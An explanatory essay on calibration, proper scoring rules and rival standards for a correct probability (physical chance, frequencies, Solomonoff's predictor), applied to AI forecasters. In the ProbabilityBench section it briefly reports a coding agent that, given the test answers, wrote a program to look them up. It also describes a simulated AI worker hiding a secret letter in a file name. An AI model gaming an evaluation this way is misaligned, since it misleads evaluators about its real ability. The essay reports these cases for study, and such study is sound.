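# What calibration means for an AI forecaster when there is no ideal predictor to compare it with

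## What calibration measures and what it leaves open

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster gives to events match how often those events occur. The forecaster can be a meteorologist, a doctor with a risk table, or a language model answering a question about next month's election. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a meteorologist gave a 30% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit atmospheric scientists with many of the methods for checking such forecasts. Machine-learning researchers now use the same methods because image classifiers and language models also produce probabilities.

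Suppose an AI system gives a 70% probability that a certain bill will become law by the end of the year. An agreed rule will settle the question as yes or no, but the event happens only once, and 70% is compatible with either outcome. What would make 70% right, and 60% or 85% wrong? The puzzle is older than AI forecasting. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) collects examples from public life. Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and Barack Obama said that the evidence on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts had left "a 55/45 situation". Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing such a number describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main candidates: support from evidence, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of the world.

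### Grouping forecasts

Evaluators measure calibration by pooling forecasts. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition. An evaluator groups the days on which a forecaster gave a probability of rain close to some value, finds the proportion of those days on which it rained, and does the same for every other value. A plot of these proportions against the stated probabilities is the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal. The procedure does not require repeated trials under constant conditions, and Dawid points out that evaluators can use it without considering the "true" probability of rain on a given day.

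Here is an invented record of twenty forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that occurred | Share that occurred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 15 points |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0 points |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |

The calibration curve's four points lie above the diagonal at 10%, on it at 40%, and below it at 70% and 90%. This is the usual shape of overconfidence, in which the stated probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies. Expected calibration error summarizes the curve as one number, the average gap weighted by the number of forecasts in each row. Here it is (4 × 0.15 + 5 × 0 + 6 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points. With so few forecasts, a single outcome can change this figure substantially. One more event in the 70% row would have cut that row's gap from 20 points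 to about 3.

How well calibrated a forecaster looks also depends on how the forecasts are grouped, because errors that show up when they are grouped by stated probability can partly cancel in a larger group. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a broader definition, on which forecasts are calibrated for any given set of events if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Over the whole table the probabilities add up to 11.1, and 10 events occurred. The forecaster looks fairly good by that measure, because the excess at 70% and 90% partly cancels the shortfall at 10%.

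Expected calibration error can also jump when forecasts barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows this with two equally common cases, one in which the event never occurs and one in which it always does. A forecaster who says 50% in both has an expected calibration error of zero. If the forecaster instead says 49.9% in the first case and 50.1% in the second, the forecasts have if anything improved, but the error rises to 0.499 because each value is now compared with the outcomes of its own case. Evaluators often respond by sorting nearby forecasts into buckets of equal width, which they need anyway when an AI system states values like 71.3% that never recur. In this example, though, the bucketed error is zero with an odd number of buckets and nearly one half with an even number, because an even number puts a boundary at exactly 50%.

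### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule takes a different route. It assigns a number to each forecast separately, once the outcome is in, and the evaluator averages the numbers. The best-known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (The original formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

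Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, had a practical worry. Under many of the verification schemes of the time, a forecaster could do better by "playing the system" than by announcing what he thought. The Brier score removes that temptation, and the proof takes one line. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability *p*, and let the report be *q*. The score that the forecaster should expect is

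*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The reported probability *q* does not affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* = *p*, so any report other than the honest one has a worse expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One example is the average absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring. Under this score, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% lowers the expected loss to 0.30. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting 100% whenever it believes the probability is above 50%.

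Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something other than its belief, and strictly proper if every other report is worse in expectation. The most widely used rule besides the Brier score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a 70% forecast is 0.36 if the event occurs and 1.20 if not. Like the Brier score, log loss is strictly proper. A dishonest report raises the expected penalty by the squared difference between report and belief under the Brier score, and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, under log loss, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes. The two rules differ most at the extremes. If an event forecast at 99% doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.98 under the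 Brier score and 4.6 under log loss, and at 100% these rise to 1 and infinity.

The *p* in the proof is the forecaster's own belief. A forecaster that reaches 70% through bad reasoning still maximizes its expected score, given that belief, by reporting 70%. Proper scoring rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it doesn't guarantee that their beliefs are good.

### Calibration and refinement

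The Brier score contains calibration as one of two parts. Group the forecasts by stated value again. Let group *k* hold *nₖ* of the *N* forecasts, all with the stated probability *qₖ*, and let *fₖ* be the share of its events that occurred. Then, in the form that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*qₖ* − *fₖ*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *nₖfₖ*(1 − *fₖ*).

The sum of squared gaps is the calibration score. It resembles expected calibration error, but uses squares in place of absolute values. The other sum is the refinement score, which measures how mixed the groups are. A group in which every event occurs, or none does, adds nothing to it, and a group in which half the events occur adds the most. Forecasters therefore get low refinement scores when they separate the events that will occur from those that won't. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that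 a similar split exists for every proper scoring rule.

In the table of twenty forecasts, the calibration score is 0.019 and the refinement score is 0.2125, which add up to a Brier score of 0.2315. Ten of the twenty events occurred, so a forecaster who said 50% every time would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. The overconfident forecaster in the table scores better than that on both Brier score and log loss (0.669 against 0.693).

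*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a cleaner example. Rain falls on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster has spotted the pattern and forecasts 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another forecasts 50% every day. The table adds a third forecaster from the paper, who has also spotted the pattern but gives less extreme probabilities.

| Forecaster | Odd days (rain) | Even days (dry) | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
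|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who is always right and the one who always says 50% are both perfectly calibrated, but only the first can help someone plan a picnic. The timid forecaster is far better than the one who always says 50%, even though it is the only one of the three with a calibration error.

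Foster and Hart explain the difference by separating the sorting of days into bins from the label on each bin. Calibration concerns the labels, which are easy to correct in retrospect. If rain fell on 40% of the days labelled 70%, relabelling those days 40% removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement score unchanged. Relabelling cannot fix poor sorting, because no new label for the single 50% bin will show which of its days are wet. The sorting reflects the forecaster's knowledge of the weather, so Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

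The advice matters in practice for machine learning. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined image classifiers on which Gupta and Ramdas had compared several recalibration methods by calibration error alone. The method that did best in their comparison sorts a classifier's probabilities for each category into buckets and replaces every value in a bucket with the frequency observed there, which merges forecasts the classifier had kept distinct. On a test with 100 image categories, Resin found that this method cut the calibration part of the Brier score by more than 90%. But the total Brier score more than doubled, and the share of images labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother recalibration method, which kept the forecasts distinct, reduced calibration error somewhat with almost no loss of accuracy.

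### The single forecast

Calibration curves and average scores describe a set of forecasts. Even when they are good, they don't determine the right probability for an individual forecast, which is what the person who asked about the bill wants to know.

Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still give different probabilities of rain for the same day. For example, 400 days might divide into four groups of 100. It rains on 80 of the days with morning cloud and falling air pressure, 50 of those with cloud and steady pressure, 50 of those with clear sky and falling pressure, and 20 of those with clear sky and steady pressure. A forecaster who looks only at the sky says 65% on cloudy days and 35% on clear ones. A forecaster who looks only at the barometer says 65% when pressure is falling and 35% when it is steady. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.2275,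 but on a cloudy day with steady pressure the first says 65% and the second says 35%. These forecasts don't contradict each other because they average over different sets of days, as Gopalan and Hu observe about two calibrated forecasts of 60% and 30% for one day.

A forecaster with both instruments would say 50% and score better, at 0.205. Dawid doubts that the number would settle if the forecaster kept adding information. To estimate the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year, an insurer can look up people of his age and sex, then those who also smoke as he does, then those who also match his diet and exercise. Each step may change the figure, and each leaves fewer people, until only Sam is left. The insurer has to choose where to stop, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Höltgen concludes that a probability is the output of a method, never a property of the event,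 and depends on the facts somebody chose to feed in and the model that processed them. On this view, Jolie was entitled to call 87% her own risk, provided she understood that another sound method could have produced another number.

Better scores do not show how close a forecaster is to the best possible forecast either, because nobody knows the best achievable score. In the world of alternating rain, a Brier score of 0.25 reflects ignorance of a simple pattern. If rain came like the toss of a fair coin, 0.25 would be the best score any forecaster could expect. Outcomes cannot always show which situation holds. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two worlds whose records would look exactly alike. In one, every day has a probability of rain of one half. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each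 day's probability is 0 or 1.

An evaluator would need a source of correct probabilities, called a reference predictor, to tell how much of a score is due to the forecaster's error and how much to the unpredictability of the events. The two main proposals are chance and an ideal inductor. Chance is a physical probability that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so the AI system's 70% would be right if the bill really had a 70% chance of passing. An ideal inductor is a mathematically defined reasoner proposed as the best possible learner from evidence. By that standard, the 70% would be right if the inductor would also assign 70% given the same information.

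We can also judge forecasters without a reference predictor, by their records, the tests their forecasts pass, and how accurate and useful those forecasts are. Dawid leans toward this approach. He compares probabilities with the outcomes of events and makes no commitment to "true probabilities". The 70% for the bill would then have no correct value to match, and a user's reasons for relying on it would have to come from the method that produced it and that method's record on other questions.

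## Physical chance as the standard

If the bill from the previous section has a physical chance of passing, the puzzle about the single forecast goes away, because the forecast has a number to match. *What is a "Good" Prediction?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this view. It calls a prediction instrumentally good if believing it led people to act better, which usually means that it gave most of the probability to what then happened. It calls a prediction epistemically good only if it matched the event's true probability. If someone bet heavily on a sunrise that was in fact very unlikely, and won by luck, their prediction was instrumentally good but not epistemically good.

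The view fits the algebra of the Brier score. If *p* is the event's chance instead of the forecaster's belief, the expected score for a report of *q* is still (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), but the first term is now the squared distance between the report and the true chance, and the second is a penalty no forecaster could avoid. The essay concedes that we often don't know an event's chance even afterwards, and that the outcome is weak evidence of it.

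### Propensity and the Principal Principle

On one view, such a probability is a tendency in physical things. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", much like a person's habit. Karl Popper later called the tendency a propensity and assigned it to the whole set-up of throwing the die. He wanted to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics about a single atom, such as its probability of decaying within 1,600 years.

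Theories of propensity have since divided into two kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On long-run accounts, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. On single-case accounts, it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three this time. Only a single-case account could supply a right answer for the bill, because the legislature won't vote on it thousands of times under the same conditions. But single-case propensities are harder to test, and the philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about them are untestable. Christopher Hitchcock objects that calling something a propensity does little to tell us what it is.

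Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), argued that science needs both credence, meaning a person's degree of belief, and objective chance. His example of a chance is that of a tritium atom decaying within a year. He connected the two with a rule that he called the Principal Principle. In simplified form, where *C* is a reasonable person's credence before any inquiry and ch(*A*) is the chance of the event *A*,

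*C*(*A* | ch(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

A forecaster who knows only that an event's chance is 0.6 should assign it a probability of 0.6. Other information can override the chance. For example, someone who has already seen a fair coin land heads should be certain of heads, even though the chance was one half. Lewis called such information inadmissible, and philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as inadmissible.

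Dawid treats the Principal Principle as a case of a more general idea, the expert assignment. A number is an expert assignment for you if, on learning that number and nothing else, you should adopt it as your own probability. For example, if a colleague started with exactly your opinions and has since seen more evidence, her probability is an expert assignment for you, though perhaps not for someone who started with different opinions. Under the Principal Principle, chance is an expert assignment for everyone.

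This property is weaker than it sounds, because two colleagues who have seen different evidence can both be experts for you and give different numbers. The principle also constrains what chance could be, but Dawid points out that it gives no guidance on how to compute or estimate one. We can apply the principle once we know that the chance is 0.6, but an evaluator who wants to check an AI system's 70% forecast first needs a way to find the chance.

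### If the world is deterministic

Lewis thought determinism ruled out chances between 0 and 1. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* traces this to the assumption that anything the laws of nature entail has a chance of 1. If today's state of the world and the laws settle whether the bill passes, its chance of passing is already 0 or 1. A forecast of 70% is then wrong whether or not it passes. The unavoidable term *p*(1 − *p*) disappears, and the squared distance from the chance is the ordinary Brier score, so an evaluator who knew all the chances would learn nothing beyond the outcomes.

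Everyday forecasts don't report quantum probabilities, even if quantum events are truly random. A meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain hasn't worked out how the decay of particular atoms might grow into a storm. The forecast usually means that in conditions like today's, it rains the next day in one case out of ten. Dawid takes this meaning from a survey of what pedestrians in five cities understood by a rain forecast. In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) likewise see a weather app's 70% as a pattern of beliefs about similar conditions that has proved reliable, rather than a measurement of a physical "rain chance".

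The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose the physical chance of rain is 98% on one in twelve of the days with a 10% forecast and 2% on the rest. The average chance is 10%, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in the long run, but the chance isn't close to 10% on any single day, and the standard requires it to be. Coin tosses seem to behave like this. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, describes a machine that tosses a coin with such fine control that it always lands with the same side up as it started, and takes this to show that quantum randomness doesn't give an ordinary toss a 50% chance of heads.

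Herrmann, replying to readers of *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, accepts that quantum mechanics is some evidence for chances in the world itself, although some versions of the theory are deterministic. Physical chance may therefore exist at the atomic scale, but this doesn't give a forecaster a probability of rain.

### Two elections

Even where intermediate chances exist, closeness to them can be a poor measure of a forecaster's work. A reader commenting on *What is a "Good" Prediction?* illustrates this with two elections.

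In one example, candidate A has a brain tumor that nobody knows about and that will cause dramatic symptoms three days before the vote. A's chance of winning is therefore very low, say 5%. A careful analyst who studies the polls and the economy forecasts 60%, while someone who dislikes A's face forecasts 10%. Judged by distance from the chance, the 10% forecast is much better, even though it had nothing to do with the tumor. Its expected Brier score is 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the analyst's.

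A defender of chance can rightly reply that such luck won't last and that the analyst will come out ahead over many elections. But this reply depends on a long record, and distance from the chance is still a bad guide to who did good work on this election.

The other election has no hidden illness, and better reasoners notice more of what matters. The scores in this table assume that A's chance of winning is exactly 80%.

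| Forecaster | The latest thing it has noticed | Probability that A wins | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing in particular | 50% | 0.25 |
| Smart | A will do better in the debate | 60% | 0.20 |
| Very smart | A poor debate will make B relatable | 30% | 0.41 |
| Extremely smart | A likely economic crash will hurt B more than anything else | 80% | 0.16 |

The very smart forecaster has understood something real that the smart one missed, yet its forecast is worse than both the smart forecaster's and the naive one's. More information helps a forecaster who uses it properly on average, but not necessarily on any particular question. The comment therefore separates how accurate a prediction was, which can be defined by its distance from the physical chance, from how good a job the forecaster did, and calls the second more interesting. Anyone choosing between AI systems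 should probably agree, because they want to know how a system will reason about the next question.

### Karl's statistics exam

Perhaps frequencies can serve as the standard in place of chance. The statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out a respectable argument for this in 1937. A person's beliefs about a series of events are exchangeable if the order makes no difference, so that "success, failure, success" is as probable as "failure, success, success". De Finetti proved that someone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series must expect the share of successes to settle at some limit. On learning that limit, the person should adopt it as the probability of success in each case.

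So the long-run frequency is an expert assignment, at least for people who share the judgment of exchangeability. Herrmann et al. conclude that we can reason as if there were chances without believing in any. A doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success is summarizing what she has learned from patients she regards as exchangeable with the next one, and needn't believe that the 60% is a physical property of the drug.

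But one event usually belongs to several series. Dawid imagines a large number of students who each sit a large number of exams, and asks for the risk that one of them, Karl, will fail Statistics. You know that students differ in ability and exams in difficulty, but not which students are more able or which exams are harder, so you treat both as exchangeable. You could look up how often Karl fails his other exams, or how often other students fail Statistics. Each frequency is an expert assignment for Karl's result, and the two will generally differ.

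In an invented example, the failure rate across all students and exams is 20%. Karl fails 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students fail Statistics.

| Information used | Karl's risk of failing Statistics |
|---|---|
| All students and all exams | 20% |
| Karl's other exams | 10% |
| Other students' results in Statistics | 40% |
| Both, adding differences in percentage points | 30% |
| Both, multiplying differences in odds | 23% |

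The estimates in the last two rows use all three failure rates. One method adds differences. Karl is 10 points below the average failure rate and Statistics is 20 points above it, which gives 20 − 10 + 20 = 30%. The other method multiplies odds, the ratio of failures to passes. The overall odds are 1/4. Karl's odds of 1/9 are 4/9 of the overall odds, and the odds of 2/3 for Statistics are 8/3 of them. The combined odds are 1/4 × 4/9 × 8/3 = 8/27, or a risk of about 23%. Both methods are sensible, but they disagree by 7 points. Dawid notes that mathematicians have found a principled way to combine the two kinds of information, but it takes advanced mathematics and is hard to apply.

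Dawid also has a counterexample to treating Karl's failure rate over endless resits of Statistics as his true risk. This rate seems a much better candidate because, if his attempts are exchangeable, no further fact about the other students or exams would change it. But if Karl gains confidence when he passes and loses it when he fails, his results might behave like draws from an urn that starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. Each ball drawn is put back with another of the same color. After three successes, the urn holds four red balls and one green, so the probability of success on the next attempt is 80%.

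The draws are exchangeable, so the share of successes converges, but it can converge to any value between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely at the start, and where the share ends up depends on the early draws. One Karl might end up passing 90% of the time and another, identical at the outset, 20%. It would be odd to call either figure the chance of passing on the first attempt, when the urn held one ball of each color. For the urn, we could use the visible proportion of one half instead, but Karl has no such proportion to observe.

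This is the reference class problem again, which the insurer faced when trying to assign Sam a probability. Philosophers usually raise it against the theory that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the propensity theory and the other main interpretations each face a version of it. For propensities, the problem is deciding what counts as part of the set-up. Karl sitting an exam, Karl sitting Statistics, and Karl sitting Statistics after a bad night's sleep are different set-ups, and presumably have different propensities to end in failure. If the set-up includes every physical detail and the world is deterministic, the propensity is again 0 or 1.

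Dawid suspects that nobody who talks about risk means to go as deep as the molecules in the thumb that tosses the coin, but he can't find a principled place to stop before that. In a footnote he asks readers not to judge his forecasts by how well they estimate "objective" individual risks, because nobody knows the values and because "there are no such things!"

### Chances that survive determinism

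Many philosophers, including Gallow, think this goes too far. A casino could hardly defend using a loaded die by pointing out that nobody knew it was loaded. Whether a die is fair depends on how its mass is distributed, and its fairness or bias helps explain how often each side comes up, which people's ignorance can't explain. So there seems to be something objective about the probabilities of dice and coins, even if the laws of nature determine the result of every throw.

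Gallow builds on the method of arbitrary functions, an old idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré made known. Suppose a roulette wheel has 36 pockets, each 10 degrees wide and alternately black and red. The croupier spins it at *V* degrees per second, and friction reduces that speed by δ every second, so the wheel turns through *V*²/2δ degrees before it stops. If δ is 50 and the pointer begins at the edge of a black pocket, a wheel spun at 500.5 degrees per second turns 2,505 degrees and stops on black. If the croupier spins it only 0.2% faster, at 501.5 degrees per second, it turns 2,515 degrees and stops on red.

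No croupier controls a spin that finely. Speeds between 475 and 525 cover fifty pockets, alternately black and red, so almost any smooth distribution of speeds over that range gives black a probability very close to one half. You don't need to know the right distribution as long as you exclude peculiar ones that heavily favor the speeds that lead to black. Gallow excludes them by admitting only distributions that would be reasonable to believe beforehand. The resulting chance therefore depends partly on the wheel and partly on what it is reasonable to believe.

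In another family of theories, the history of the universe determines the chances. Lewis later proposed that the laws of nature belong to the theory that best summarizes that history by balancing simplicity, informativeness and fit. A theory fits better the more probable it makes what happened, and chances are the probabilities in the best theory. Lewis still thought that determinism ruled out chances between 0 and 1, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes two later accounts that allow such chances under determinism. Barry Loewer lets the summary include probabilities for the universe's initial conditions. Carl Hoefer lets it cover any regularity that is useful to people, so there could be an objective chance that a train runs late even without a law of nature about trains.

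These accounts make a decent case for chances in casinos, and perhaps on railways, but they help much less with the bill. In roulette, the outcomes alternate so finely that reasonable disagreements about the spin hardly affect the probability. If a vote depends on two undecided legislators, reasonable disagreements about what they are thinking change the probability a great deal. A summary of useful regularities has a different difficulty, because the bill belongs with other bills from its party, on its subject and in election years. Somebody would have to decide which regularity counts, which is the same problem as Karl's.

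### Probabilities known by construction

Sometimes we know the probabilities because somebody built them in. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) uses such cases to test language models against exact answers. It has three small simulated worlds, in which a model must predict whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, or whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name. In each world, a set of factors with known probabilities completely determines the outcome. The model reads a short memo that gives only some of these factors. To find the exact probability of a "yes", the researchers add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce the same memo, then calculate what share of that total leads to a "yes".

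The probability of cheating in the smuggling case can be calculated by hand. The worker cheats with probability one half. If it cheats, it writes the secret letter at a certain position in a random 16-letter identifier. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of *m* letters, and sees one of them at that position. That particular letter would appear there with probability 1/*m* if the worker cheated and 1/26 if it did not, so the probability of cheating is 26/(26 + *m*). With eight candidate letters, that is 76.5%.

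Because the exact answers are available, the benchmark can score each forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the part of the expected log loss that a better forecaster could remove. A score of zero means every forecast was exact.

Dai and colleagues compared eight ordinary generative models with eight "decision models", which return a probability directly. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities on papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on smuggling and defaults. The decision models were mostly cheaper, and they made up ten of the fourteen entries that no other entry beat on both price and accuracy.

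More examples did not reliably help. On papers, the average divergence of a decision model called Jev fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with fifty, while that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Always answering with the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% is calibrated but uninformative, and the benchmark's published figures imply that it would have scored about 0.36. With fifty examples, Luna therefore did worse than this constant forecast, although the forecast had the advantage of using the true acceptance rate.

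Scoring against the exact probabilities also exposes success that comes from copying the answers, which scoring against outcomes alone would miss. In one experiment, the researchers gave a coding agent access to the test answers, and it wrote a program that looked them up. The program was right 100% of the time on one set of default cases. Scored against the exact probabilities, its yes-or-no answers had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible reader of the memos would achieve, because it had copied the actual outcomes, including the unlikely ones.

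The 76.5% in the smuggling case is the right answer for a reader of that memo, but it is not a chance in Lewis's sense, because the hidden factors already settle whether the worker cheated. Suppose the letter at the critical position is *h* and the auditor narrows the secret from *a*–*h* to four letters. If they are *e*–*h*, the probability of cheating rises to 86.7%, and if they are *a*–*d*, it drops to zero. The first happens with probability 88.2% and the second with 11.8%, so the weighted average of the two answers is 76.5%. Dawid describes the general pattern, in which probabilities based on more information scatter around those based on less. He thinks this justifies intermediate probabilities for a deterministic system as long as the deciding facts are inaccessible. ProbabilityBench therefore supplies a standard relative to an information base.

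That standard is hard to apply to open-world questions, even though the memos have realistic subjects. Dai and colleagues can compute it because they chose every factor and every probability, and because fixed phrases in the memo convey exactly the facts they intended. For a real bill, nobody has written down the joint probabilities of everything that could affect it, and nobody can list the information base of an AI system that has read a large part of the internet.

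A good score is still evidence that a model has the useful ability to learn a relationship from a few dozen cases, ignore irrelevant details such as the number of figures in a paper, and give sensible probabilities for new cases from the same source. Forecasting the bill also requires two skills that the benchmark doesn't test: working out which facts matter when nobody has put them in a memo, and noticing when past cases have stopped being a guide. Bad scores may be more informative than good ones, because a model that gets worse with more evidence in such a simple setting is unlikely to do better at forecasting what a legislature will do.

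## Solomonoff's universal predictor as the standard

Unlike the cases in ProbabilityBench, the bill comes with no starting probabilities. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single set of starting probabilities for every question. Some researchers still regard the predictor they define as the ideal learner, and on their view a correct forecast would match its probabilities. This standard doesn't depend on physical chances, so it would still apply if the world were deterministic.

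Matolcsi (May 2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, illustrates the appeal of this standard with a man who gives a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. If probabilities are only personal opinions, he is no more mistaken than someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. With an ideal learner as the standard, we could tell him that the learner would assign a probability nowhere near 50%.

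### Building the predictor

The predictor works on sequences of 0s and 1s. For example, we might write a 1 for every day the sun rises and ask for the probability that the next bit is also a 1.

A forecaster has to assume something about which sequences are likely. If every sequence of a given length were equally probable, the forecast for another 1 after a million 1s would still be 50%, because half the sequences that begin that way continue with a 1. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that past success can't supply this assumption, because expecting what worked before to keep working is itself a prediction from a past pattern.

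Solomonoff's hypotheses are all the rules for assigning probabilities that a computer program could carry out. They include fixed patterns, such as "always 1", and random processes, such as the toss of a fair coin. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length of its program in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. Without that restriction, there would be 2ⁿ programs of each length *n*, so the weights for each length would add up to 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

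After each observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Its next forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. Here is an invented example with only three programs, after four 1s in a row.

| Hypothesis | Program length | Starting weight | Probability it gave to four 1s | Share of the weight now | Its forecast of another 1 |
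|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 91.4% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/16 | 5.7% | 50% |
| Four 1s, then only 0s | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 2.9% | 0% |

The weighted average is 94.3%. The programs "always 1" and "four 1s, then only 0s" fit the evidence equally well. The shorter one gets 32 times as much weight only because of its length, in keeping with Occam's razor.

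### The regret bound

The main argument for the predictor is a guarantee about its log loss. Base-2 logarithms measure this loss in bits, so a 50% forecast adds a loss of exactly one bit whatever the outcome. The total loss on a sequence *x* is −log₂ *P*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the bits that occurred.

Let *Pₖ* be any predictor in the mixture and *wₖ* its starting weight. The mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least Σ *wᵢPᵢ*(*x*), with equality if the weights add up to exactly 1. No term of this sum is negative, so

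*P*(*x*) ≥ *wₖPₖ*(*x*).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor *k* + log₂(1/*wₖ*).

The extra loss, called regret, is therefore at most minus the logarithm of the rival's weight. If the rival has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than the rival. This is a total for the whole sequence, so it averages at most 0.02 bits per forecast over 1,000 forecasts and 0.00002 over a million. The bound holds however the sequence is generated, even if an adversary chooses every bit.

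It also works for mixtures that people can build. A system that averages 1,000 forecasting models in this way, starting with equal weights, will trail the best of them by at most about 10 bits.

A related theorem shows that if a computable random process generates the sequence, the mixture's forecasts converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities of that process. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes this guarantee from the regret bound. Convergence depends on the world being computable, whereas the regret bound only requires the rival forecasting methods to be computable. The second assumption is much easier to accept, since we could hardly use methods that aren't computable.

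### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that a universal prediction method should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and that people should be able to compute its forecasts. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

For any forecaster whose probabilities a program can compute as exact fractions, we can build a sequence against it one bit at a time. We compute the forecaster's probability that the first bit is a 1. If this is below 50%, we make the first bit a 1, and otherwise we make it a 0. We then show the forecaster that bit and choose the next one by the same rule, and so on forever.

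Suppose a rule sets each bit of a sequence to a value that the forecaster gave a probability of at most 50%. The forecaster's log loss is then at least one bit per forecast. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the forecaster and apply the rule. That program predicts every bit with certainty, so its loss is zero. After *n* forecasts, the forecaster's total loss exceeds the program's by at least *n* bits, so no constant bounds the gap.

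A forecaster that uses Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* 1s in *n* observations. Its first probability is 1/2, so the first bit is a 0. Its next probability is 1/3, so the second bit is a 1. The probabilities continue 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The pattern is simple, but the forecaster never learns it because Laplace's rule only counts the 1s and ignores their order.

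We could add "alternate between 0 and 1" to a mixture that also contains Laplace's rule. The new mixture would learn this sequence, but it would be another computable forecaster, with a troublesome sequence of its own. Solomonoff's full mixture does learn every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. To run it, we would need a list of exactly those programs that keep producing forecasts, and no procedure can tell in general which programs will get stuck. (The statistician David Oakes later proved a related result about calibration.)

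### Solomonoff and Levin's repair

Solomonoff also described a version that Leonid Levin later made rigorous. It includes programs that get stuck. A computer can list all programs, but it can't pick out the ones that never stop producing output.

The Solomonoff–Levin probability of a sequence *x* is the probability that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output beginning with *x* when its program is an endless series of coin tosses. The tosses produce any particular *n*-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the weights are the same as before.

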